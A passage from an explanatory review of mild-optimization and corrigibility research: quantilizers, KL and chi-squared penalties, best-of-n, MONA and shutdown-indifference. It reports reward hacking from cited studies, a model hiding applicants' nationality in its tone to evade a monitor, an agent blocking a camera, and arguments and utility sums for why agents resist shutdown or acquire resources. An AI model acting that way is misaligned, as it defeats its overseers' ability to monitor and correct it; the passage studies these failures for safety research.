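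In most real tasks an agent cannot earn rewards by staying in one place, so it has to choose among plans. Choosing at random among high-scoring plans may not help, because their rewards could all come from the same corrupt situation. Everitt and colleagues define a quantilizer that looks for plans whose rewards come from different situations, but it needs far too much data, memory and computation to be practical.

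They also speculate that a quantilizer could have avoided a real failure, in which an agent in a boat-racing game circled a lagoon to collect points and never finished the race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so a quantilizer that gave up this 20% could have chosen from many strategies that win.

### When quantilizing beats imitation and maximizing

Carey divides what the designers want into the reward they wrote down, *U*, and an unknown remainder, *I*. Human demonstrations provide the base distribution, and the average of *I* over them is at least −*k*, which means the demonstrators mostly take care of anything the designers may have forgotten to mention. The strategy with the best guarantee depends on how good or bad *I* can be.

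| The unknown remainder | Best strategy | Guaranteed average performance |
|---|---|---|
| Can be arbitrarily bad, but no better than *c* | Quantilizing | Quantilizer's average *U* − *k*/*q* − *c*(1 − *q*)/*q* |
| Can be arbitrarily good, but no worse than −*c* | Maximizing or imitating | Highest *U* − *c*, or demonstrators' average *U* − *k* |
| Can be arbitrarily good or bad | Imitating | Demonstrators' average *U* − *k* |

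In the second case, a maximizer can lose at most *c*, so there is little reason not to maximize if *c* is small. In the third case, the demonstrations might include one action that does enormous hidden harm and another that does equal hidden good. The two cancel out if the agent takes both exactly as often as people do. A quantilizer might drop the good action and keep the harmful one, so it has no guarantee.

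Even in the first case, quantilizing has the better guarantee only if it raises the score by more than the extra harm it risks. Suppose *k* is 1, *c* is 0 and *q* is 0.1. The quantilizer could lose 10 points to hidden harm and imitation only 1, so the top 10% of demonstrations must score more than 9 points above the average.

The first case may be realistic for a narrow task in which people's ordinary actions have no huge unnoticed benefits. It is less plausible for a system that acts widely in the world, where an action could have very large hidden benefits or harms.

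Carey also tested quantilizers on three tasks with a deliberately poor proxy. He ranked recordings of people doing each task by their proxy score, kept the top fraction, and trained a neural network to imitate those. For comparison, he trained one network to imitate all the recordings and one agent to maximize the proxy.

In the first task, a car had to climb out of a valley as quickly as possible, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right at each step. The maximizer stayed on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish line. In the second, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded it for how far it leaned forward at the ankle. The maximizer leaned forward and fell over. In the third, a pinball game, the maximizer trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely, a strategy the designers were assumed to dislike.

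The quantilizers had better true performance than the maximizer in all three tasks. They did clearly better than imitation only with the hopping robot, and only at *q* = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation with the car and in the pinball game. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilizing "outperforms baselines on these tasks", but this is true only of the comparison with maximizing.

The theory gives quantilizing a guarantee only in the pinball game, where the hidden part of the reward could never be positive, but quantilizing worked best with the robot. Carey explains that the guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, whereas his learned from a limited sample of recordings and imitated the best of them only approximately. With 380 pinball recordings, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 has only 38 games to learn from. In the human recordings, leaning forward also correlated with good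 hopping, so choosing recordings by the proxy selected better performances.

### Where the base distribution comes from

The guarantee depends on a base distribution that is safe on average. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) ask where designers would get one and how they would estimate its average error.

Imitating people is the natural answer, but it requires progress on robust human imitation, another of the agenda's eight problems. Also, if a very accurate imitator predicts with near certainty what a person will do, it puts nearly all the probability on one action, and the quantilizer will usually choose that action. A less accurate imitator gives the quantilizer more options, but many of them are the imitator's own errors, which people have no particular reason to trust.

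Testing can't easily establish that the distribution is safe enough. To be 95% confident that fewer than one action in a million causes a catastrophe, the designers would need to observe about three million actions with no catastrophe. They would also have to run these tests where a catastrophe would do no harm, and that setting might differ from the real world in ways that matter.

### Limiting a maximizer's output

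Another objection is that a quantilizer is only a maximizer that must describe its strategy in about log₂(1/*q*) bits. This is fewer than 7 bits for *q* = 0.01 and about 20 bits for *q* = one in a million.

In a long list of strategies drawn at random from the base distribution, on average one in every 1/*q* is in the top fraction *q*, so a maximizer can reach such a strategy by naming its position in the list, which takes about log₂(1/*q*) bits. Conversely, if the base distribution consists of random computer programs, a program *n* bits long makes up roughly one part in 2^*n* of the distribution, so a quantilizer with *q* slightly smaller than that will do at least as well as the best program of that length. According to the objection, if restricting a maximizer's output doesn't make it safe, quantilizing doesn't either.

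The second half of the argument assumes that short programs are common in the base distribution. They are if the designers choose strategies at random from everything a computer can express, which would be a bad choice of distribution. But if the base distribution consists of things a person might do, 20 bits can only select among those. The objection is more convincing when *q* is very small, because the selection can then reach actions that people would take only extremely rarely.

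### Successors and long-run goals

A satisficer may build a maximizer because doing so meets its threshold. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this if handing its decisions to a maximizer is a bizarre action under the base distribution. Arbital also calls this the key advantage of quantilizing over satisficing. Demski and Garrabrant are more doubtful, since a quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep the same rule when it improves itself or builds new agents.

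These views are compatible. The only thing that stops a quantilizer from building a maximizer is that people rarely build one. This protection weakens where people do build powerful optimizers, and Arbital notes that a sufficiently intelligent human might eventually get lazy and build an AI to do the work. Alex Turner's results on power-seeking also apply to quantilizers.

Quantilizers may also be poorly suited to long-run goals, because they limit unlikely successes in the same way as unlikely disasters. Arbital points out that if a good future is very unlikely as things stand, a quantilizer would tend to fall short of it, because reaching it would make an improbable outcome too probable.

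### Choosing q

Demski and Garrabrant suggest that designers could choose *q* by deciding how much error they can accept. If the proxy's average error under the base distribution is at most *e*, the proxy will overestimate the quantilizer's chosen action by at most *e*/*q* on average. Designers willing to accept an error of *r* could therefore set *q* = *e*/*r*. With an average error of 0.1 points and an acceptable error of 5 points, *q* would be 2%.

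They also see a danger in being able to adjust *q*. Lowering it appears to improve performance while the risk grows, possibly until a sudden failure. A developer who has had good results at 2% will be tempted to try 1%.

Jeremy Gillen proposes deriving *q* from theory instead of choosing it by hand, so that the agent optimizes harder only as its proxy improves. In the example, a proxy with half the error would allow *q* to fall from 2% to 1% while the bound stayed at 5 points. The agent would still favor actions that the proxy overrates, but the damage should stay roughly constant as the proxy improves. People might also be less tempted to change a value derived from theory.

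The designers would still need a reliable estimate of the proxy's average error, which rare mistakes can dominate. If the proxy overrates one action in a million by 100,000 points, that action alone adds 0.1 to the average error. A check of a few thousand actions would almost certainly miss it.

There is also no established way to train an advanced system to quantilize, as a writer at Forethought, a research organization, noted while discussing a related idea. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training AI systems so that each additional unit of money or computing power is worth less to them than the last. Such a system can still maximize its expected score, but it has less reason to gamble.

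Suppose a system has a 50% chance of seizing all available resources. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, it will accept a guaranteed share only if that share is at least half. If it values them by their square root, a quarter is enough, and with stronger risk aversion it would accept much less. Risk aversion therefore reduces the offer needed to give a system with a bad goal a reason to cooperate, whereas quantilizing limits how far a system goes in pursuing whatever goal it has.

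### Aiming for a range

A different approach gives the agent a target range, so that a higher score is not always better. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) call this target an aspiration in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. It can cover several measurements at once. For instance, a shopper might want exactly ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The work is part of the SatisfIA project, and *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes the project's approach as largely complementary to quantilizing.

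With a single measurement, the method works roughly as follows:

1. For each available action, calculate the lowest and highest expected totals that the agent could still reach after taking it.
2. Choose a preferred action by any criterion the designers like.
3. If the target lies within that action's range, take the action. If not, choose at random between it and an action that misses in the other direction, with probabilities that keep the average on target.
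4. Observe the result, set a new target for the remaining steps, and repeat.

Suppose the target is an expected total of 10. The preferred action leads to totals between 12 and 20, and another action leads to totals between 0 and 8. The agent can flip a coin to choose between them, then aim for 12 if it takes the first and 8 if it takes the second, for an average of 10.

Dima and colleagues prove that this procedure meets any achievable target. The proof requires an accurate model of an environment with a finite number of situations, none of which the agent can revisit. The target applies only to the average, so an agent with a target of one pink car could paint none half the time and two the other half. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that make the total vary less.

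Additional safety criteria can guide the free choice in step 2. One is to avoid situations from which the agent could make the world very unpredictable, either deliberately or through an internal failure. Another is to stay close to a default policy, such as one learned from people. Dima and colleagues advise using these criteria to make safer actions more likely while leaving some randomness in the choice, because maximizing the criteria could cause the same problems as maximizing the original goal.

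An aspiration of "at least this much" can resemble satisficing. But as the agent updates its target after each step, the target's upper end may drop below the highest total the agent could still reach. The agent must then avoid maximizing, even where a satisficer could still maximize. Quantilizing isn't a special case of the method, although a modified version of the method can reproduce it when there is only one measurement.

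An aspiration doesn't limit harm that the designers failed to measure, as the quantilizer's 1/*q* bound does. If the fruit shopper's measurements leave out theft, stealing ten apples meets the target perfectly, and only the additional criteria might prevent it. The paper's numerical experiments measure how much computation the method needs, so they don't show how well those criteria work when the goal is wrong. The target can also be too ambitious. An agent that needs exactly a trillion paperclips has a limited goal, but pursuing it could still do enormous damage.

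## Limiting optimization in trained models

Developers of language models already limit optimization so that they don't over-optimize their reward models. They usually start with a network trained to predict text and train it further on answers that people wrote. People then compare pairs of the model's answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Finally, the developers look for answers with high scores, either by using reinforcement learning or by leaving the model unchanged and using best-of-*n* sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of *n* answers to each prompt.

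There are four main ways to limit optimization in trained models. Early stopping ends reinforcement learning before the score reaches its maximum. A KL penalty lowers the reward as the model moves away from the original one. Best-of-*n* sampling restricts the search to *n* answers. Training with a short planning horizon, which is still mostly experimental, rewards each step without counting later rewards.

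The KL penalty takes its name from KL divergence, an average measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If the original model gives output *x* with probability *π₀(x)* and the new model gives it with probability *π(x)*, then

KL = sum of *π(x)* × ln(*π(x)* / *π₀(x)*)

KL divergence from the original model is measured in nats and is 0 for an unchanged model. If a model stops producing outputs that made up half of its original probability and doubles the probability of the rest, its divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. With a KL penalty, reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward minus λ × KL, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

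### Over-optimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true quality of answers changes as optimization continues. A large "gold" reward model stood in for people, as in Coste and colleagues' tests. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold score.

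The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these formulas fit the gold score:

Best-of-*n*: *d*(α − β*d*)

Reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β ln *d*)

Here α reflects the initial benefit of optimization and β how quickly over-optimization removes it. The best-of-*n* curve is a parabola that peaks at *d* = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, the gain would peak at 1.25 at 6.25 nats and disappear at 25 nats. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, or about 6 nats, then tested it up to *n* = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

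Larger reward models and more data gave better gold scores, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-*n* sampling for the same effect, so a KL limit that suits one method may not suit the other.

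The KL penalty made training settle earlier, much as early stopping would, but did not improve the best gold score available at a given distance from the original model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings, and Coste and colleagues later found that a small penalty helped when combined with conservative ensembles.

Training a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, does not prevent over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score. Correcting for the length of answers did not reduce over-optimization and may have made it worse.

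### How much optimization the data support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. With *M* comparisons and a budget of *K* nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of ln *M* or of *K*, whichever is smaller.

The rule comes from a simplified model in which the true quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. In this model, moving *K* nats from the original model can raise the average quality by at most σ√(2*K*), however good the reward model is. The amount of comparison data also limits the gain, because *M* comparisons cover at most 2*M* answers and provide no information about the rest. The best of 2*M* draws is on average at most about σ√(2 ln 2*M*) above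 the mean.

The budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. By this rule, using 500 times as many comparisons, 300,000 instead of 600, would justify about 6.2 more nats and raise the ceiling on quality by roughly 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule over that range, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each proxy, they found the value of *n*, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score on new prompts. With the smallest proxy and clean labels, the square root of ln *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, which is not significantly different, and a straight line in *M* explained 57.1%. For the larger proxies, the square root fit better when the labels were clean. The diminishing returns are therefore clear, but the exact formula is less certain.

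The theory explains the plateau in true quality better than the decline that follows. In the proof, the proxy makes the best possible use of the data, so true quality levels off as the budget grows. A trained reward model isn't guaranteed to use the data that well, and more optimization can favor answers it scores too highly. The experiments also used another reward model in place of people, and imitated reinforcement learning by reweighting sampled answers instead of training a new model.

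### Best-of-n and the quantilizer's cap

Best-of-*n* sampling keeps the expected hidden harm to at most *n* times the original model's, the same bound as for a quantilizer with *q* = 1/*n*. The method can return an output only if that output is among the *n* samples, and the chance of this is at most *n* times the output's original probability.

We can also calculate how far best-of-*n* moves from the original model. Let *u* be the share of the original model's outputs that score below a given output, and assume no ties. For a single sample, *u* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of *n* samples, its density is *n* × *u*^(*n* − 1), which is also the ratio between the new and original probabilities. Since the average of ln *u* for the best sample is −1/*n*,

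KL = ln *n* + (*n* − 1) × (average of ln *u*) = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

Best-of-*n* sampling with *n* = 100 and a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 both make any output at most 100 times as likely as it was under the base model. Best-of-*n* moves the output distribution about 3.6 nats from the base model in KL divergence. The quantilizer moves it ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, because it always chooses from the top 1%, while the best of 100 samples falls outside the top 1% about 37% of the time. Best-of-*n* therefore optimizes somewhat less for the same cap, and it is easier to use because nobody has to estimate where the top 1% begins.

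The cap loosens as *n* grows. With 12,500 samples, the number Coste and colleagues used, an output that was originally one in a million could appear about 1.2% of the time. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that the damage from a faulty reward model can also grow with *n*. The proof uses an answer that the reward model overrates and that the original model gives with a probability of at least 3/*n*, so it will be among the *n* samples more than 95% of the time.

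The resulting loss of true quality, compared with a better policy, is at least about 0.17 × √*n* × ε, where ε is the reward model's typical error on the original model's answers. The square root appears because the typical error can be small even when the error on a rare answer is large. If all the squared error falls on an answer with probability 3/*n*, the error on that answer is ε√(*n*/3). With ε = 0.01, the loss in this worst case is at least about 0.017 at *n* = 100 and 0.17 at *n* = 10,000.

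### What a KL limit allows

A limit on KL divergence alone does not cap the increase in any output's probability so tightly. Suppose the original model gives a harmful output once in a million times. Training raises this to 10% and scales every other output down equally. The divergence is

0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.000001) + 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.999999) ≈ 1.151 − 0.095 ≈ 1.06 nats

A quantilizer multiplies the probability of everything above its threshold by 1/*q*, so its divergence is ln(1/*q*). At 1.06 nats, 1/*q* is about 2.9, and the harmful output can appear at most 2.9 times in a million. The KL limit is so much weaker because it averages logarithms. It lets the harmful output become 100,000 times as likely because the logarithm of 100,000 is only 11.5 and has a weight of only a tenth in the average.

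Whether training would actually produce this change depends on the reward model. As Aouad and colleagues note, the best policy under a KL penalty has a known form:

*π(x)* is proportional to *π₀(x)* × exp(*r(x)*/λ)

where *r(x)* is the score of output *x*. If every other output has the same score, the harmful one reaches 10% when its score is 11.6 × λ higher. A bounded reward therefore restores a cap. If no two scores can differ by more than *B*, no output becomes more than exp(*B*/λ) times as likely. The cap may still be very loose, since it is about 22,000 when *B* = 1 and λ = 0.1.

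### Heavy-tailed errors

If scores are unbounded, rare but enormous errors can make a KL penalty completely ineffective. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. It distinguishes light-tailed errors, such as those that follow a bell curve, from heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are much more common. If the proxy reward has a heavy tail, some policy earns an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original model in KL divergence.

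Suppose the proxy reward overestimates an output's quality by more than *t* points with probability 1/*t*², so the original model produces an error above 1,000 points once in a million outputs. Raising that rate to 1% adds at least 10 points to the average reward and about 0.08 nats of KL divergence from the original model. Raising the rate of errors above a million points to one in 100,000 outputs also adds at least 10 points, but only about 0.00015 nats. The other 99.999% of outputs are unaffected, so true quality hardly changes even though the proxy reward rises substantially.

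The result is much better when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty then raises true quality without limit, provided quality has no upper bound.

Heavy-tailed errors are a problem for quantilizers too. Kwa and colleagues also study agents that choose only among outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than true quality, raising the threshold eventually brings average true quality back to the original model's level. A quantilizer's cap on harm would still hold, but the selection would no longer improve average quality.

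Tests on two open reward models found mostly light-tailed scores. Scores from one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, roughly followed a bell curve across 16,000 outputs from a Llama chat model. A direct search for high-scoring text found an output that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. But this output was so improbable under the Llama model that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from that model and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

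This is reassuring about these two models, but a light-tailed score doesn't prove that the error is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think errors probably depend on true quality in practice, which would violate an assumption behind their positive result. They also expect that future reward signals may have heavier tails.

### Chi-squared penalties

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose replacing KL divergence with chi-squared (χ²) divergence, which averages the probability ratios themselves instead of their logarithms:

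χ² = average of *π(x)*/*π₀(x)* over the new model's outputs − 1

Raising the probability of the one-in-a-million output to 10% gives a χ² of about 10,000, so even a loose limit on χ² would prevent it. The table shows the highest probability that each kind of limit allows for that output. The limits match a quantilizer with *q* = 0.35, except that best-of-7 has a slightly higher KL divergence.

| Limit | Highest probability of a one-in-a-million output |
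|---|---|
| Quantilizer with *q* = 0.35 | 2.9 in a million |
| Best-of-7 | 7 in a million |
| χ² of at most 1.88 | About 1,400 in a million |
| KL of at most 1.06 nats | About 100,000 in a million |

A χ² limit lets an output with a small original probability *p* rise to about √(χ² × *p*), so rarer outputs can increase in probability by a larger factor, whereas a quantilizer puts a fixed cap on that factor. Early stopping is not in the table because it limits the number of training steps, which does not determine any of these probabilities.

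The χ² penalty comes with a different guarantee, about average performance. Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy has a correlation of *r* with the true reward when the agent follows its original behavior. If we measure both rewards in standard deviations, the proxy equals *r* times the true reward plus √(1 − *r*²) times an error that is uncorrelated with it. A change in behavior with divergence χ² can shift the average of this error by at most √χ². It follows that

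true improvement ≥ (proxy improvement − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)) / *r*

If *r* is 0.8 and χ² is 1, error can subtract up to 0.6 from the agent's apparent improvement. An improvement of 0.8 on the proxy then guarantees a true improvement of at least 0.25. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, notes that a weaker correlation means the agent should stay closer to its original behavior during training. But designers who cannot measure the true reward can only estimate *r*.

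Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to the situations an agent reaches as well as to its choices in each one. A penalty on choices alone could be small for a driver who makes one wrong turn and then drives normally, even though that turn may leave the driver in the wrong town for the rest of the journey.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested a penalty on changes in the situations an agent reaches, relative to its original behavior. The tasks were traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and a language model with a learned reward. In the traffic task, autonomous cars had to reduce everyone's commuting time, but the proxy rewarded them for average speed. Higher speeds normally go with shorter commutes, but optimizing speed without a limit made commutes longer than under the original behavior. The same failure occurred in the other tasks. They report that, in every task, the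 penalty let the agent earn a higher true reward than its original behavior did. The χ² version was less sensitive than the KL version to the strength of the penalty and often earned a higher true reward.

### Staying close to an imitator

All of these limits measure distance from a base model, which may be only an imitation of the people designers trust. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying close to an imitator does not ensure staying close to those people. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator can't rule it out and gives it a probability of 0.1%. A new agent that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero KL divergence from it but infinite KL divergence from the people.

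The problem is worst in new situations, where the imitator has the least evidence about what people would do. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator that considers every computable theory of human behavior and gives more weight to simpler ones. For any theory, there is another that agrees with it until some unprecedented event and then predicts that people will maximize the agent's reward. The training data can't distinguish the two. If the second theory takes 20 more bits to describe, the imitator gives it about a millionth of the first one's weight. An agent can then switch to maximizing reward for a penalty of about 14 nats, however carefully people behaved in the training data.

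More training data helps very little. It makes some events familiar, but simple events that have never happened before keep occurring, and each gives the agent another chance to switch.

Cohen and colleagues looked for a milder version of this in a real language model. They trained an agent based on Mixtral to play a teacher, and rewarded it when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. The agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and the program measuring sentiment scored the empty replies as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silent turns. After that, the base model assigned a high probability to further silence, so staying silent used almost none of the remaining budget.

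A budget of 10 nats allows an agent to adopt a pattern that the base model produces about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that human teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence even that often. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the base model over the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time, the base model over the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time, and the 10-nat agent over the 20-nat agent 82.3% of the time.

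The reward was deliberately crude, so these percentages are weak evidence about commercial training. A more general lesson is that developers should monitor the total KL divergence over a whole conversation. The empty replies were at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget, even though the KL per word was lower.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues suggest a pessimistic imitator, which would consider several plausible models of the trusted people and give each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models gave an action probabilities of 5%, 0.1% and 0, the imitator would give it 0, and no agent within a finite KL limit could take it. The imitator's probabilities may sum to less than 1, and the agent would ask for help with the remaining probability. This combines a limit on optimization with ambiguity detection. If the correct model is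 among those the imitator considers, then with high probability the agent would stay at least as close to the trusted people as the KL limit requires. No one yet knows how to compute a good approximation of the pessimistic imitator for a large language model.

Quantilizing or best-of-*n* sampling from an imitator has a similar weakness, because it caps the probability of harm at a multiple of the imitator's probability of causing harm, not a trusted person's.

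### Short horizons with an overseer's approval

A short planning horizon limits which consequences an agent learns to pursue, but not how far it can move from its original behavior. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, introduced a version called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action sets up a later one that earns an undeserved reward.

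Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action to maximize

current reward + expected later rewards

MONA replaces the later rewards with a prediction from an overseer:

current reward + overseer's approval

The approval reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be for the rest of the task. A chess coach could similarly approve a move that prepares an attack without waiting to see who wins. The agent can therefore learn to plan ahead, but only through steps that make sense to the overseer. It gets no extra reward for an early step that helps it exploit a flaw later, even if the overseer would not have noticed the flaw.

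Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An overseer model scored the tests for correctness but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that bad code could easily pass. With MONA, the model earned a lower measured reward, but its solutions did better on separate, high-quality tests.

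In the second environment, the model reviewed loan applications. It first rewrote each one without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision using only the rewritten text, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality determined the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow matched that decision only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone. It described the same finances favorably for a Welsh applicant and critically for an English one, which let it recover the applicant's nationality in the second step. The monitor almost never penalized this. With MONA, the model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

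The third environment was a small grid where an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead used one box to block the camera, then pushed both boxes into the hole for a double reward, but an agent with a horizon of one step did not. Adding errors to the overseer's approval meant the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, closer to the horizon at which it would learn to block the camera.

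The benefit depends on where the approval comes from. In another version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model completed each application, and its decision determined the approval for the rewritten text. The agent again learned to encode nationality, because this improved the copy's decisions. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a step seems good to the overseer, not on observed results.

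MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. It could also write a misleading explanation to win the overseer's approval. Designers therefore have to make the steps small enough for the overseer to judge.

MONA's drawback is that an agent will not learn good strategies that its overseer cannot recognize. Farquhar and colleagues cite AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move. Partly for this reason, they recommended against using MONA on the systems of the time, where developers could still notice and correct most reward hacking. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the grid experiment and identifies building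 a good approval signal as a central difficulty in areas such as medicine and self-driving cars.

### Google DeepMind's assessment

In Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, Shah and colleagues consider both kinds of limit and prefer short horizons. They cite MIRI's 2016 agenda for the intuition that finding a reward hack takes more optimization than finding the intended behavior. But they expect satisficers and quantilizers to reduce performance too much, because both restrict all of an agent's planning and execution. They therefore think that limiting the amount of optimization is unlikely to improve safety enough to justify the lost performance.

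Shah and colleagues treat a short horizon differently because it leaves performance on short tasks intact, and approval can restore some of the ability to plan further ahead. They also expect that overseers can judge some steps they would not have thought of themselves. For example, a programmer may recognize that a test covers an important unusual case even if they would not have thought to write it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this method also has a downside and that researchers still need to measure it.

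The plan does not measure how much quantilizing reduces performance. A reduction is still plausible on difficult tasks, because a quantilizer will rarely solve a task that people almost never solve, unless *q* is very small. Four of MONA's seven authors also worked on the plan, so the plan's preference for short horizons is not an independent endorsement of MONA.

The evidence for limits is stronger on tasks that the original model already does fairly well. On Gao and colleagues' curves, stopping near the peak gives better answers than continuing. Laidlaw and colleagues, including Anca Dragan, who also co-wrote the DeepMind plan, found that a penalty improved true performance in every environment they tested. In these cases, limits lose nothing because the optimization they prevent would have made the results worse.

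However, the limit that gives the best average answers may be too loose to prevent rare disasters. In the earlier example with α = 1 and β = 0.2, taking the best of 1,000 samples gives a gain of 1.25, close to the peak, but a disaster with a one-in-a-million chance per sample could then occur in up to one in 1,000 answers. Taking the best of 10 would lower that risk to at most one in 100,000 and the gain to 0.90, so a limit 100 times tighter reduces the benefit by a little over a quarter.

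## Removing incentives to gain resources and resist correction

Limiting how hard an agent optimizes restrains it, but the agent may still have reasons to gather resources or avoid shutdown. The last problem in MIRI's 2016 agenda is to remove those reasons, which are called instrumental incentives because having resources and staying on help achieve almost any goal.

### Why most goals favor survival and resources

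The standard argument comes from *The Basic AI Drives*, in which Omohundro (2007) claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against change and acquire resources, unless designers explicitly counteracted these tendencies. The published version, Omohundro (2008), opens with a chess-playing robot. Nobody programs the robot to protect itself, but it cannot play chess while it is off, so a plan that keeps it on scores higher. If its owners also taught it checkers, it would play less chess, so it has a reason to resist the new goal. Extra computers could help it find better moves, which gives it a reason to break into other people's machines.

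Omohundro (2016) reports in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble following this argument, although some adults in his audiences objected furiously.

Taylor and colleagues infer from the argument that an agent with almost any objective has reason to stop people from redirecting it, avoid destruction, use resources more efficiently, acquire more of them and improve its own thinking. By 2016, researchers had designs that dealt with one of these incentives at a time, mainly the incentive to avoid shutdown. Taylor and colleagues hoped for a general method that would remove many at once, including some that nobody had foreseen. Such a method would also make mild optimization easier, because designers could tune a system until it was just capable enough for its task without worrying that it would acquire more computing power and start maximizing.

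A designer could instead penalize each bad behavior separately, with one penalty for deception, another for blocking the shutdown button and so on. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) find this unsatisfactory because, if an agent gains by misleading its programmers, a penalty for deception gives it a reason to look for ways of misleading them that the penalty doesn't cover. Even if the search fails, the designers have built a machine that looks for ways to harm them. Soares and colleagues compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

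Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' corrections, despite the usual incentives to resist. It should tolerate being switched off, avoid manipulating its programmers, repair or report broken safety measures, and make sure any agents it builds are corrigible too. They study shutdown because it is the simplest kind of correction, not because they expect to attach literal shutdown buttons to advanced systems.

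### Compensating an agent for shutdown

Making an agent indifferent to shutdown can remove its incentive to avoid it. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person holding a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign that it has turned against people. The AI would normally have to seize the detonator before doing anything else. If it valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, it could leave the detonator alone, because seizing it would only complicate the plan. This design should leave people in control of the detonator if the AI turns against them, but it doesn't stop the AI from doing so.

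Suppose an agent gets a utility of 10 from running on and 2 from shutting down, and loses 1 if it disables its shutdown button. If it is sure that someone will press the button, it will disable it, because that leaves it with 9 instead of 2. More generally, if the chance of a press is *p*, leaving the button alone gives the agent 10 − 8*p* on average, so it does better by disabling the button whenever *p* is above 12.5%.

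The designers can change this by adding a bonus to the value of shutting down.

| Bonus for shutting down | Value if someone presses the button | Value if nobody does | Value of disabling the button | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 9 | Prevent the press |
| 8 | 10 | 10 | 9 | None |
| 9 | 11 | 10 | 9 | Cause the press |

With a bonus of 9, the agent would give up as much as 1 unit of utility to have someone press the button. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent that couldn't reach the button might deliberately do something harmful to frighten its programmers into pressing it.

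A bonus slightly below 8 would also work, because the agent loses 1 by disabling the button. At 7.5, shutdown is worth 9.5, still more than the 9 the agent would get by disabling it. But a more capable agent might find a way to disable the button and lose only 0.1, and then 7.5 would be too low. The less the agent loses through manipulation, the more exact the bonus has to be.

It also has to change with the agent's prospects. If the agent wins a lottery and running on is suddenly worth 50, a fixed bonus of 8 leaves shutdown 40 points behind. Soares and colleagues therefore use a variation on Armstrong's method that recalculates the bonus for each action *a*:

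bonus(*a*) = expected value of the normal goal if nobody presses the button − expected value of shutting down if someone does

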